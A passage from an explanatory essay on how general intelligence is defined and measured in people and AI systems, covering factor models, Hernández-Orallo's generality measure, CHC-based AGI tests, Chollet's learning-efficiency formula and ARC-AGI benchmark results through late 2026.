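People in Thomson's model still have a *g* score, which is their total over all 100 abilities. A test that uses 50 of them correlates with this total at about 0.71. The total predicts scores on every test but doesn't cause them, just as a stock market index doesn't make share prices fall. Krakauer cites a similar view from Savi and colleagues, that psychometric *g* summarises a system without causing it.

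The explanation's weak point is that it needs a lot of overlap between tests. If each test used only 10 of the 100 abilities, the correlations would be about 0.1. To match human data, tests as different as vocabulary and mental rotation must each use around half of the mind's abilities. Process overlap theory, a later version by Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, makes the overlap more plausible by concentrating it in processes that many tests require, such as the control of attention. But a process that nearly every test requires resembles a modest general ability.

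### Abilities that help each other grow

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another explanation in 2006. Their theory, mutualism, holds that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because each helps the others develop. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading adds to vocabulary.

In a simplified version with two abilities, each one's final level $x$ is the level $K$ it would have reached alone, plus a fraction $m$ of the other's level:

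$$x_1 = K_1 + m x_2, \qquad x_2 = K_2 + m x_1.$$

Suppose $K_1$ and $K_2$ are independent and vary equally between people. Solving the two equations then gives a correlation between the abilities of

$$r = \frac{2m}{1+m^2}.$$

If each ability gains a quarter of the other's level, the correlation is 0.47. The two abilities share no component and have no outside cause, yet they correlate almost as strongly as Thomson's tests.

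The three explanations lead to different predictions about the effects of changing a single ability. If Spearman was right, training that affects only the factor specific to vocabulary will not improve arithmetic, but anything that raises *g* will improve both. If Thomson was right, strengthening one small ability will slightly improve scores on every test that uses it and no others. Under mutualism, the benefit should spread gradually to other abilities. Experiments that follow individuals over time could distinguish these predictions, unlike a bigger table of correlations from a single sitting.

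### From a population to an individual

Even if a single variable explains the differences between people, it need not correspond to a mechanism in any one of them, because a pattern across a population can be absent or even reversed within individuals. For example, people who exercise a lot tend to have lower resting heart rates, but exercise raises a person's heart rate while they are doing it.

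If everyone had exactly the same general ability, it also could not produce correlations between tests, so factor analysis would not find it, even though no one would be any worse at reasoning. The share of variation that *g* explains therefore describes a group and does not measure how general any one person's intelligence is. A group with a very strong general factor can still include a few extreme specialists.

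The problem is worse for machines because they have no natural population to sample. If a researcher adds a thousand copies of one unusual program to the sample, the general factor will change even though no system has become more or less general.

### Generality separated from capability

In 2021 José Hernández-Orallo, who designed the C-test, and several colleagues proposed a measure of generality for a single individual. It uses the difficulty of problems to separate generality from capability. Capability is the level of difficulty an agent can reach, and generality is how consistently it solves problems below that level. A fully general agent solves every problem up to some level of difficulty, which may be low, and none beyond it.

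If $\psi(h)$ is the share of problems of difficulty $h$ that the agent solves, its capability $\Psi$ is the area under the curve, and its spread $S$ measures how far the curve is from a clean step:

$$\Psi = \int \psi(h)\,dh, \qquad S = \sqrt{2\int h\,\psi(h)\,dh - \Psi^2}.$$

Generality is $1/S$, which is infinite for a perfect step. A normalised version runs from −1 to 1. The table applies these formulas to four imaginary agents on a difficulty scale from 0 to 10.

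| Problems the agent solves | Capability | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Half at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only those above difficulty 5 | 5 | 7.1 | −1 |
| All up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

An agent that solves half the problems at every difficulty might be a specialist that solves every problem in half the domains and none in the others. The measure detects this without a list of domains, so it avoids arguments about how to count them. However, it gives the same score to an agent that succeeds at random half the time in every domain.

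Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to people, animals and machines. They gave 496 people mazes of varying difficulty and found an average normalised generality of 0.31. About 13% of participants scored below zero, which means they failed more on the easy mazes than on the hard ones. Capability and generality were almost unrelated in this group, with a correlation of 0.03. No single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation, but some individuals were still very general.

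On letter series from the C-test, simple programs that look for arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most people. They solved some difficult series based on these progressions but missed easy ones based on other patterns. In object recognition, people had higher capability and generality than macaques and six types of neural network. The two measures correlated at 0.92, which the researchers suspected was partly due to the experiment's design.

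They also tested Spearman's "law of diminishing returns", the hypothesis that *g* is weaker in more able groups. If it holds, generality as they measure it should fall as capability rises. Nearly all their data showed no such relationship. The clearest exception was a set of programs that classify iris flowers.

All these results depend on the scale of difficulty. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers is hard for a person and trivial for a pocket calculator, while recognising a cat is the reverse. On a scale based on human mistakes, the calculator solves hard problems and fails easy ones, so it scores as extremely specialised. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues prefer scales based on the problem itself, such as the number of items to remember or the length and running time of the shortest program that gives the answer. These don't depend on a population, but someone still has to choose the scale,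 much as they would a reference machine for universal intelligence.

The measure is environment-centred because it uses only an agent's results. Its designers say it does not replace the idea of general intelligence as a broad mental capacity.

### Ten domains of human cognition

One can describe general intelligence as a set of abilities rather than a single quantity. *AI Evaluation* (2014) defines a cognitive ability as a property of individuals that lets them perform well in a range of information-processing tasks. It concedes that this may look like a mere change of perspective, from problems to the systems that solve them. The change also has a practical drawback, because the name of an ability does not determine which tasks should test it.

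Psychologists widely use Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory to describe intelligence. It combines more than a century of factor analyses and has three levels, with the general factor, *g*, at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Nearly all major intelligence tests now follow it, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025).

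In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) turned the theory into a test for machines. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. Their test covers ten domains, each worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

| Domain | Example of a task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens if a glass bottle falls on concrete | 8 | 9 |
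| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a problem in geometry or calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Infer a hidden sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Update a short list of numbers | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a conversation from yesterday | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, without inventing facts elsewhere | 4 | 4 |
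| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The website for *A Definition of AGI* lists scores for these two models only. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and companies have released several generations of stronger models since, so its score of 57 is not an estimate of what AI can do now. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who co-authored the definition, gave a 50% chance that some public model would score above 95 by the end of 2028. He and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most of the gaps but thought long-term memory storage would need a breakthrough.

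### How much the total depends on the list

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the test's designers cannot revise the list of domains to suit a verdict, because the list comes from an independent theory. They still had to decide how to adapt human tests to machines, how much weight to give each domain and how to combine the scores.

Those decisions can change a model's score considerably. Three of the ten domains concern memory and one concerns speed. If we average the three memory domains into one and leave out speed, seven domains remain, and GPT-5's score rises from 57% to 70%, while GPT-4's rises only from 27% to 29%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to emphasise breadth, but they acknowledge that other weights would be reasonable.

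An average can also hide a serious failure. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a system that scores 90% overall but 0% on long-term memory storage, and so would have a form of amnesia. They recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* instead treats general intelligence as "coherent sufficiency" across domains and compares totals under different kinds of average, some of which give more weight to low scores.

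One way to penalize weaknesses is to use a geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root. This gives GPT-5 a total of 0 because it scored zero for memory storage. But a single point in that domain would raise the total to about 49%, while the ordinary average would rise only from 57% to 58%. A geometric mean this sensitive to one point is hardly a better guide to progress than an average that can hide a total failure, which is a good reason to look at the profile of scores before the total.

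### Faculties or groups of tasks

Hendrycks and colleagues write as if they were measuring parts of a mind. They refer to "cognitive machinery", compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest components, and want to test underlying abilities rather than tasks that a system might solve by compensating for a weakness. Although this aim is agent-centred, their scoring is not, because a system that solves all the tasks gets 100% whatever is inside it.

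Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for cases in which a system uses a strength to cover for a weakness. A language model may keep a very long text in its working memory because it cannot store new memories, or search the web because its own recall is unreliable. They say that such methods create an illusion of general ability. Khoja and Hiscott give a practical reason to agree. They argue that a long context is not a workable substitute for memory over weeks or months, and that the model starts afresh in each new session.

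That reason concerns performance, so an environment-centred definition can accept it. If an engineer solved the problem by giving a model a searchable diary, and the model then recalled every conversation accurately a year later, it would pass the tests of memory storage. Anyone who still denied that it had long-term memory would be making a claim about mechanism. Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory does not support such a claim, because it groups tests by how people's scores correlate and does not specify what a memory must be made of.

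The theory also doesn't guarantee that a test isolates the same faculty in a machine as in a person. Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of visual puzzles, is a standard test of reasoning in people. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when they received the puzzles as text instead of images. A low score on the image version would suggest poor reasoning in a person with normal sight, but in these models much of the problem was probably perception.

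### DeepMind's taxonomy

In March 2026 Google DeepMind published its own list of ten faculties in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. Metacognition is a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking, and executive functions include planning and inhibition. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, require a system to combine several of the basic ones.

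The researchers propose to evaluate a system in three stages:

1. Test it on many tasks for each faculty, using problems it has not seen before.
2. Give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education.
3. Calculate what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each faculty, and present the ten results as a profile.

Unlike Hendrycks and colleagues, DeepMind's researchers say explicitly that they are concerned with what a system can do, not how it does it. They treat memory as one faculty because the division into short-term and long-term memory reflects mechanisms in the human brain that AI systems may not share. They leave speed off the list because it depends partly on hardware, but they still want to measure it. Their taxonomy therefore groups tasks by faculty without making claims about mechanism. The exception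 is "thought generation", the production of internal thoughts, which they admit may be impossible to evaluate.

In their scheme, a system that falls below the human median on any faculty has "significant cognitive weaknesses". By that standard, most people do too. If the ten faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. If every pair correlated at 0.5, as in Thomson's example, and scores followed a normal distribution, one in 11 would be. Reaching the median on all ten may be a sensible target for AGI, but it is a higher standard than matching a typical person.

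DeepMind has published no results for real systems in this framework, only three hypothetical profiles. One obstacle is a lack of good tests. When DeepMind announced *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, it offered $200,000 in prizes for new tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

### One factor in AI benchmark scores

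Researchers have also found a general factor in machines, stronger than the one in people, by treating AI models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) found that it accounted for 66% of the variation between models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks and found a single factor that explained 75%. Krakauer analysed 19 models on five benchmarks and put the figure at 90%.

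A general factor does not have to reflect a shared inner capacity. If lookup tables of different sizes each contain answers to the same five benchmarks in equal proportions, a bigger table will score higher on all five. One factor will then explain nearly all the variation in scores, although no table can reason.

Real models differ from lookup tables, but their abilities also improve together for several reasons. Newer models tend to be better at everything. Krakauer removed the trend over time and found that the first component still explained 77% of the variance, so release dates are not the full explanation. But removing the trend does not correct for differences in size and training compute, which can be enormous even between models released on the same day. Companies also train their models on overlapping data and optimise them for well-known benchmarks.

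The choice of benchmarks can also affect the general factor. In the 2023 analysis, the researchers suggested that their factor was probably inflated because the tests were too similar, and they declined to call it artificial general intelligence. Krakauer reports that they preferred "artificial general achievement", because the scores seemed to reflect acquired knowledge more than fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* does interpret its result as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

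Krakauer argues that the general factor is now breaking up. On four benchmarks, it explained 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024, when companies began to sell models specialised in reasoning. The later figure comes from four models, which Krakauer acknowledges are too few to confirm the change.

Krakauer's other evidence of specialisation is that most correlations between benchmarks become negative once the general factor is removed. This is largely an effect of the arithmetic. When five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the first component, the remainders for each model must add up to nearly zero. Five quantities that always add up to zero and vary equally have an average correlation of exactly −0.25, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The correlations that stayed positive, between competition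 mathematics and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic and programming, are more interesting because they suggest two groups of skills. This grouping is tentative because the data cover only 19 models.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 (August 2025) scores 144 on this index, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) scores 155.

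An index like this makes it possible to compare models tested on different benchmarks, which is useful because a benchmark no longer separates new models once they all get nearly full marks. But the index gives each model one number by design, and would do so even if models had two or three separate abilities, so it cannot be evidence that there is only one. Testing that would require checking whether the single number predicts results on new and different tasks as well as several numbers would.

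If a single capacity determined how well a model does at everything, two models with the same index score should rarely differ much on a set of new tasks. Finding many large differences would therefore be evidence against such a capacity. Finding few would be weaker evidence for it, because models that differ mainly in size and amount of training would tend to keep the same order on new tasks even without one.

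## General intelligence as efficiency in learning

A model can earn high benchmark scores because it learns quickly or because its developers trained it on a huge amount of similar material, and the scores alone do not show which. Some researchers therefore define general intelligence by how an agent learns, and François Chollet has proposed a formula for how efficiently it learns.

### How developers can buy skill

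Chollet argues that developers can reach any level of skill at a task they know in advance, either by building in knowledge or by adding training data. An engineer who solves an intelligence-test puzzle and writes the solution as a program has used intelligence, but the program is no more intelligent than the paper a proof is written on. To illustrate the use of training data, Chollet imagines a table that stores past situations, each with a good action, and responds to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. With unlimited data, the table could master any video game because every situation would closely resemble a stored one, but it would be no better at handling unfamiliar situations.

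OpenAI Five, a system that beat top players of the video game Dota 2, had trained on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its public release, players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably.

The quick learner's skill is therefore better evidence of intelligence than the chess engine's, as long as the games it learns are new to it.

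The argument shows only that skill at a known task is not enough. Including unfamiliar tasks would be one remedy, but Chollet goes further and includes the knowledge and practice behind a skill in the measure.

### Wang's and Bennett's definitions

Pei Wang's definition, adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, also makes learning essential. Under this definition, the system has limited memory and processing power, works in real time, so that a new task can arrive at any moment and with a deadline, and is open to any input, including evidence against its beliefs. A traveller who has ten minutes to find the station in an unfamiliar city is in this position. A standard chess engine also has limited memory and time, but it deals only with legal chess positions and does not learn from the games it plays.

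Under Wang's definition, a quick learner is intelligent on its first day, before it has succeeded at anything. The definition is less helpful for comparing two adaptive systems, because it has no formula for how much more intelligent one is.

Michael Timothy Bennett, who objected to universal intelligence as a measure of software, also defines intelligence as adaptation. Bennett's proposed standard for AGI is an "artificial scientist", a system that can plan and carry out useful experiments, learn cause and effect, and balance seeking new knowledge against using what it already knows. Research is a good test of adaptation because nobody can supply the answers in advance. It is also a demanding test, since most people never do research, and unlike Wang's definition, it refers to a particular kind of work.

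### Chollet's formula

Chollet's measure gives each system a number. The system trains on a task and then produces a program, which has to deal with new situations in that task without any further help from the system. The intelligence of the system is

$$I = \operatorname*{Avg}_{T \in \text{scope}} \left[ \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\, \frac{GD}{P + E} \right].$$

Here $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving task $T$, and $\omega_T$ is the value of solving it. A curriculum $C$ is one possible course of training, and $p_C$ is its probability. The sum includes only the curricula after which the system reaches the required skill, so a system that learns a task only some of the time gets a lower score. The other terms are:

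- **Scope:** the set of tasks over which the formula takes the average.
- **Generalisation difficulty ($GD$):** how far the solution goes beyond what worked in training.
- **Priors ($P$):** how much of the solution the system contained at the start.
- **Experience ($E$):** how much new and relevant information the system received in training.

Chollet defines the last three with Kolmogorov complexity, $K$. Let $S$ be the shortest program that solves the task, $A_0$ the system's initial state, and $R$ the shortest program that would have done perfectly in training. $K(S \mid A_0)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $S$ when it can use $A_0$ as input. Then

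$$P = \frac{K(S) - K(S \mid A_0)}{K(S)}, \qquad GD = \frac{K(S \mid R, A_0)}{K(S)}.$$

Experience adds up the reduction in uncertainty about $S$ that each training step makes possible. If $A_t$ is the system's state at step $t$ and $d_t$ is the data it receives there, then

$$E = \frac{1}{K(S)} \sum_t \big[ K(S \mid A_t) - K(S \mid A_t, d_t) \big].$$

Repeated information does not count against a fast learner that has already absorbed it, but it counts again against a slow learner that missed it the first time.

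Generalisation difficulty is the least intuitive of these terms. In one of Chollet's examples, a system learns that −0.75 has the label "false" and 0.15 has the label "true". The simplest rule that fits both points labels negative numbers "false" and positive numbers "true". If the next number, −0.1, is also "true", this rule fails, but a longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearest one succeeds. Chollet concludes that preparing for an uncertain future can require more than the simplest summary of the past. This differs from Legg and Hutter's approach, which relies on Occam's razor.

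### A simplified example

Suppose there is only one task, and its shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. Two systems learn to solve it every time, and the task's generalisation difficulty is 0.5 for both. To keep the arithmetic simple, let $\omega_T \theta_T = 1$.

| | Slow learner | Fast learner |
|---|---|---|
| Solution already built in | 400 bits | 200 bits |
| New, relevant information in training | 1,600 bits | 800 bits |
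| Priors plus experience | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Intelligence | 0.25 | 0.5 |

A test of final skill would score the two learners equally, but the fast learner needs half the priors and half the experience, so its intelligence is twice as high. The slow learner's 1,600 bits exceed the length of the whole solution because it needed much of the information more than once. In practice the gap might be wider, since a system that starts with more of the solution usually has a lower $GD$ too.

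The chess engine scores 0 under the formula if its program already contains a full solution to chess, because its priors are then 1 and its generalisation difficulty is 0. The Resilient Expert, which has a ready method for every job, scores 0 on every job for the same reason. The quick learner scores well, even though the other two would outperform it on its first day.

### Why the measure is mixed

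The score depends on something in the agent besides its policy, because two agents with the same policy can have different scores. Suppose we copy the quick learner and add to the copy's memory a library of finished solutions that it never opens. The two agents behave identically. But the copy's initial state contains the solutions, so its priors rise to almost 1 and its score falls to almost 0, which is odd because it never uses them.

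The formula depends on the information in an agent, not on its mechanism, as the example of a giant lookup table shows. Suppose someone makes the table by running a short learning program on every possible history up to some length and recording its choices. Despite its size, the table has low Kolmogorov complexity because the short program can regenerate it. It therefore has about the same priors as the program and can get much the same score, although it only looks up entries. Anyone who thinks real learning requires a particular kind of process needs a different definition.

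The formula also depends on the tasks. Suppose one agent learns languages twice as efficiently as another but spatial puzzles half as efficiently. Which agent is more intelligent depends on the values $\omega_T$ assigned to languages and puzzles, just as the ranking of two AI systems depended on how much each kind of work counted. Chollet accepts this and calls the value of one scope over another "entirely subjective".

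Chollet compares general intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and throw well, so fitness tests would produce a general factor, but even the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus. Chollet likewise treats general intelligence as a matter of degree within a scope of tasks, which fits Chollet's earlier denial that any intelligence is general without qualification. Chollet recommends human tasks as the scope because they are the only ones we can meaningfully assess at present, and rejects Legg and Hutter's attempt to measure every agent on one absolute scale.

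### The difficulty of measuring priors and experience

Nobody can calculate $P$ or $E$ exactly, because Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable. Even estimating them roughly is difficult when the system is a large language model. Its training data may contain trillions of words, and nobody knows how much of the solution to a given task is in them.

It is also unclear when the learning starts. If we measure from when a model meets a new task, its earlier training counts as priors. If we measure from before any training, the same information counts as experience, and any repetition the model needed counts against it. The same question applies to people, since a thirty-year-old who sits a test has had evolution and thirty years of practice.

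Chollet concedes that fully quantifying priors is generally impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. A test for both people and machines should therefore assume only the knowledge people are born with. Chollet takes the list of this knowledge from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology that infants expect objects to persist and move as wholes, expect some things to act on goals, and have a basic sense of small numbers and geometry. Systems with more extensive priors should not take such a test, a rule that excludes every large language model if applied strictly.

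A less strict reply is that most of a model's knowledge does not matter, because the formula counts only priors that are relevant to the task. Knowing French history barely lowers a model's score on a puzzle with coloured squares. If a task is unlike anything in the training data, we can treat the relevant priors as small without measuring them. The strength of this reply therefore depends on how good the evidence is that the task is new.

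### Why users may prefer skill

A hospital that buys a program to read X-rays wants to know how often the program is right, and has little reason to care whether it learned from a thousand images or a hundred million. Inefficient learning also matters less for software than for people, because every medical student has to learn to read X-rays from scratch, whereas a company can train a model once and copy it.

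Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when the only aim is to perform a specified task. Efficiency matters when the task changes in ways the program's developers did not foresee. If a new disease appears and only fifty images of it exist, a program that needs a million examples cannot learn to recognise it. A hospital might therefore want to know both how accurate the program is now and how many examples it would need to learn something new. The objection is a good reason to measure skill as well, but it does not show that skill and intelligence are the same thing.

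### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

In 2019 Chollet published a test based on these ideas, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each task shows about three pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. In one task, for example, a red object moves until it touches a blue one. The test-taker then applies the rule to a new grid and has to get the size and every square of the answer right. Each task has its own rule, and some tasks are private so that developers can't prepare for them. Two people who took the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

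AI systems did much worse on these tasks. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that 913 teams entered the first competition in 2020, and that the winner solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying vast numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. The foundation, which Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, has run the competition since 2024. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that MindsAI reached 55.5% that year and the best open-source system 53.5%. The open-source system used test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters on the examples in each puzzle just before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3, which reason at length before answering, also made progress that ordinary language models had not.

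ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same grids but rules that take more steps to work out. People need about 300 seconds for a typical task, up from 30 seconds in the first version. At least two untrained people solved each task. The winner of the 2025 competition scored 24%, but systems without the competition's limits on computing power were already improving quickly. In December 2025 the start-up Poetiq reached 75% on the public tasks with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, for less than $8 per task, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025).

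| Version | Released | Human baseline | Early AI score | Highest score by late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 97% and 98% (two people) | About 20% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | At least two people solved each task | 24% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | At least two people completed each game | Below 1% | 100% |

The last column comes from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists commercial and open models. The early scores for the first two versions come from competitions with tight limits on computing power.

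Some of the improvement may come from training on similar puzzles rather than from more efficient learning. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a company can ask a model to invent puzzles of the same type, solve them and check the answers, then train on the successful reasoning, repeating the process for millions of puzzles. The foundation believes that AI companies have trained their models on such material, whether deliberately or not. Its evidence includes a reasoning trace from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The prompt gave the grids as plain numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, yet the model used ARC-AGI's colour code, referring to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI data, but not that it had memorised the answers to the private tasks.

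### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with short video games that have no instructions. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid of coloured squares and can use up to five keys, an undo button and a click on any square. The player has to discover what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it, so each game is a small version of the experiments Bennett's artificial scientist would perform. *Schema* (2026) reports 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games.

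The games assume only Core Knowledge, and each must differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. The foundation's practical check for novelty resembles Chollet's use of Kolmogorov complexity. Two games are probably too similar if one program that solves both is at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. This check is lenient because games with much in common could still pass it.

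The foundation measures efficiency by the number of actions a player takes. If a typical person completes a level in $h$ actions and the agent takes $a$, the agent's score for the level is based on

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2.$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as the person therefore gets 25%, as *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes, and one that takes three times as many gets 11%. Later levels count more toward the score.

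The human figure comes from a study of 486 members of the public, described in *VISTA* (2026). Ten people tried each game for the first time, with at most 30 minutes to finish it. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number of people did. Because the baseline excludes people who failed, it is stricter than the performance of an average participant. ARC Prize says humans can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of its ten players completed every level.

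Leading models did very badly on ARC-AGI-3 at first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%. OpenAI objected that the test software discarded the model's reasoning after every action. For *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI kept the reasoning and had the software summarise long histories. GPT-5.6 Sol then completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used the same settings for every company's models to keep the comparison fair.

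### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and ARC Prize tested it on the semi-private games. The model scored 62.7% with the standard test software, which let it carry forward only the notes it wrote. It scored 99.9% with software that also preserved its hidden reasoning state between moves and condensed long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* breaks the results down by how much reasoning the model was set to do.

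| Reasoning setting | Standard software | Reasoning state preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The model did better at the lowest reasoning setting with its state preserved than at the highest setting without it. The standard software is fairer for comparing companies because it gives every model the same interface. The result with preserved state seems more relevant for comparing a model with people, because human players do not forget their reasoning after every move.

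GPT-6 Astra was also efficient. On the maximum setting, with its reasoning state preserved, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Models tended either to miss how a game worked or to understand it and then play about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected that even a model that solved the games would need much more exploration than a person. GPT-6 Astra kept notes in its own shorthand, such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", to track the state of the game and plan its moves.

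ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It does not claim that GPT-6 Astra meets this definition, although AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) records that some technology executives said that month that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize had warned when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test's games are small and predictable and have fixed goals, unlike most situations in which people learn.

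### What counting actions leaves out

In Chollet's terms, the number of actions roughly measures experience within the game, but not priors. GPT-6 Astra needed little practice in each game, but its results do not measure how much relevant knowledge it brought from training. If OpenAI trained it on thousands of similar games, its priors were high and the generalisation difficulty was low, and both would reduce its score on Chollet's formula. Human players also have priors, and many have played video games for years, so the comparison does not control for priors on either side.

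The action count also leaves out computation, since a model can spend any amount of time computing between moves. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $18,800, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed. It estimates that the electricity to power a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent. This difference matters by Wang's standard, but not by Legg and Hutter's.

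Systems with small or explicit priors come closer to the test Chollet described in 2019. Mithil Vakde trained a small model from scratch on the ARC puzzles alone, in an hour and a half on one graphics card. It solved 44% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7% of those in ARC-AGI-2. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde argues that the benchmark remains unsolved for anyone interested in learning from little data. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger report that their program, which has no neural network and is guided by hand-written versions of Core Knowledge, solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at a cost of $0.000035 each. Both systems have far less skill than GPT-6 Astra, but nobody knows whether they are less efficient in Chollet's sense, because nobody has measured a large model's priors well enough to calculate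 its efficiency.

### Results since September 2026

The ranking of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on ARC-AGI-3 depends on the test software. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% in November with its reasoning state preserved, and 70.3% with the standard software. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard software with 81.2%, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), but its best result on ARC Prize's list is 97.7%.

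Systems that run offline on modest hardware have also improved. ARC Prize announced the results of the 2026 competition on 4 December. Four teams passed the 85% needed for the ARC-AGI-2 Grand Prize, and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that reached 75.56% on the ARC-AGI-3 competition's public leaderboard with an open model on a single graphics card. The system plays a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules, then writes down which guesses it has confirmed or ruled out. Frieder did not train the model on the test games, so whatever it learned about them during play is in its notes and current context.

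Faisal reports that ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas as well as applying known ones.

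## Whether internal architecture decides the matter

An ARC-AGI-3 score depends only on the player's moves, so a neural network, a hand-written program and a person who make the same moves get the same score. Two older arguments imply that such a score leaves out something important. The first is that only machines with a particular architecture can handle the range of problems that people can, and the second is that a machine could handle that whole range without having any intelligence.

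### The physical symbol system hypothesis

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, a lecture printed in 1976, Newell and Simon (1975) proposed that physical symbol systems have "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action".

A physical symbol system is a machine that stores physical patterns, called symbols, and combines them into expressions. It can create, change, copy and destroy these expressions. An expression designates an object if it enables the system to affect the object or to behave in ways that depend on the object. For example, a record in a payroll program designates an employee if the program uses the record to pay that person. The system can interpret an expression that designates a process it can carry out, such as a line of computer code. The system must also be able to build any expression and have practically unlimited room to store expressions.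 General-purpose computers come close to this description.

Newell and Simon use "necessary" to mean that every system with general intelligence will prove, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. They use "sufficient" to mean that any large enough physical symbol system could be organised to show general intelligence. They describe general intelligent action as behaviour that suits the system's ends and the demands of its environment in any real situation, within some limits of speed and complexity.

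That description is environment-centred, since it concerns success and does not mention symbols. The hypothesis is therefore an empirical claim about which machines can be generally intelligent, and Newell and Simon accept that it could be false. They compare it to the biological doctrine that all living things consist of cells. If the definition of intelligence included symbols, the "necessary" half of the hypothesis would be true by definition.

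### What neural networks do to the hypothesis

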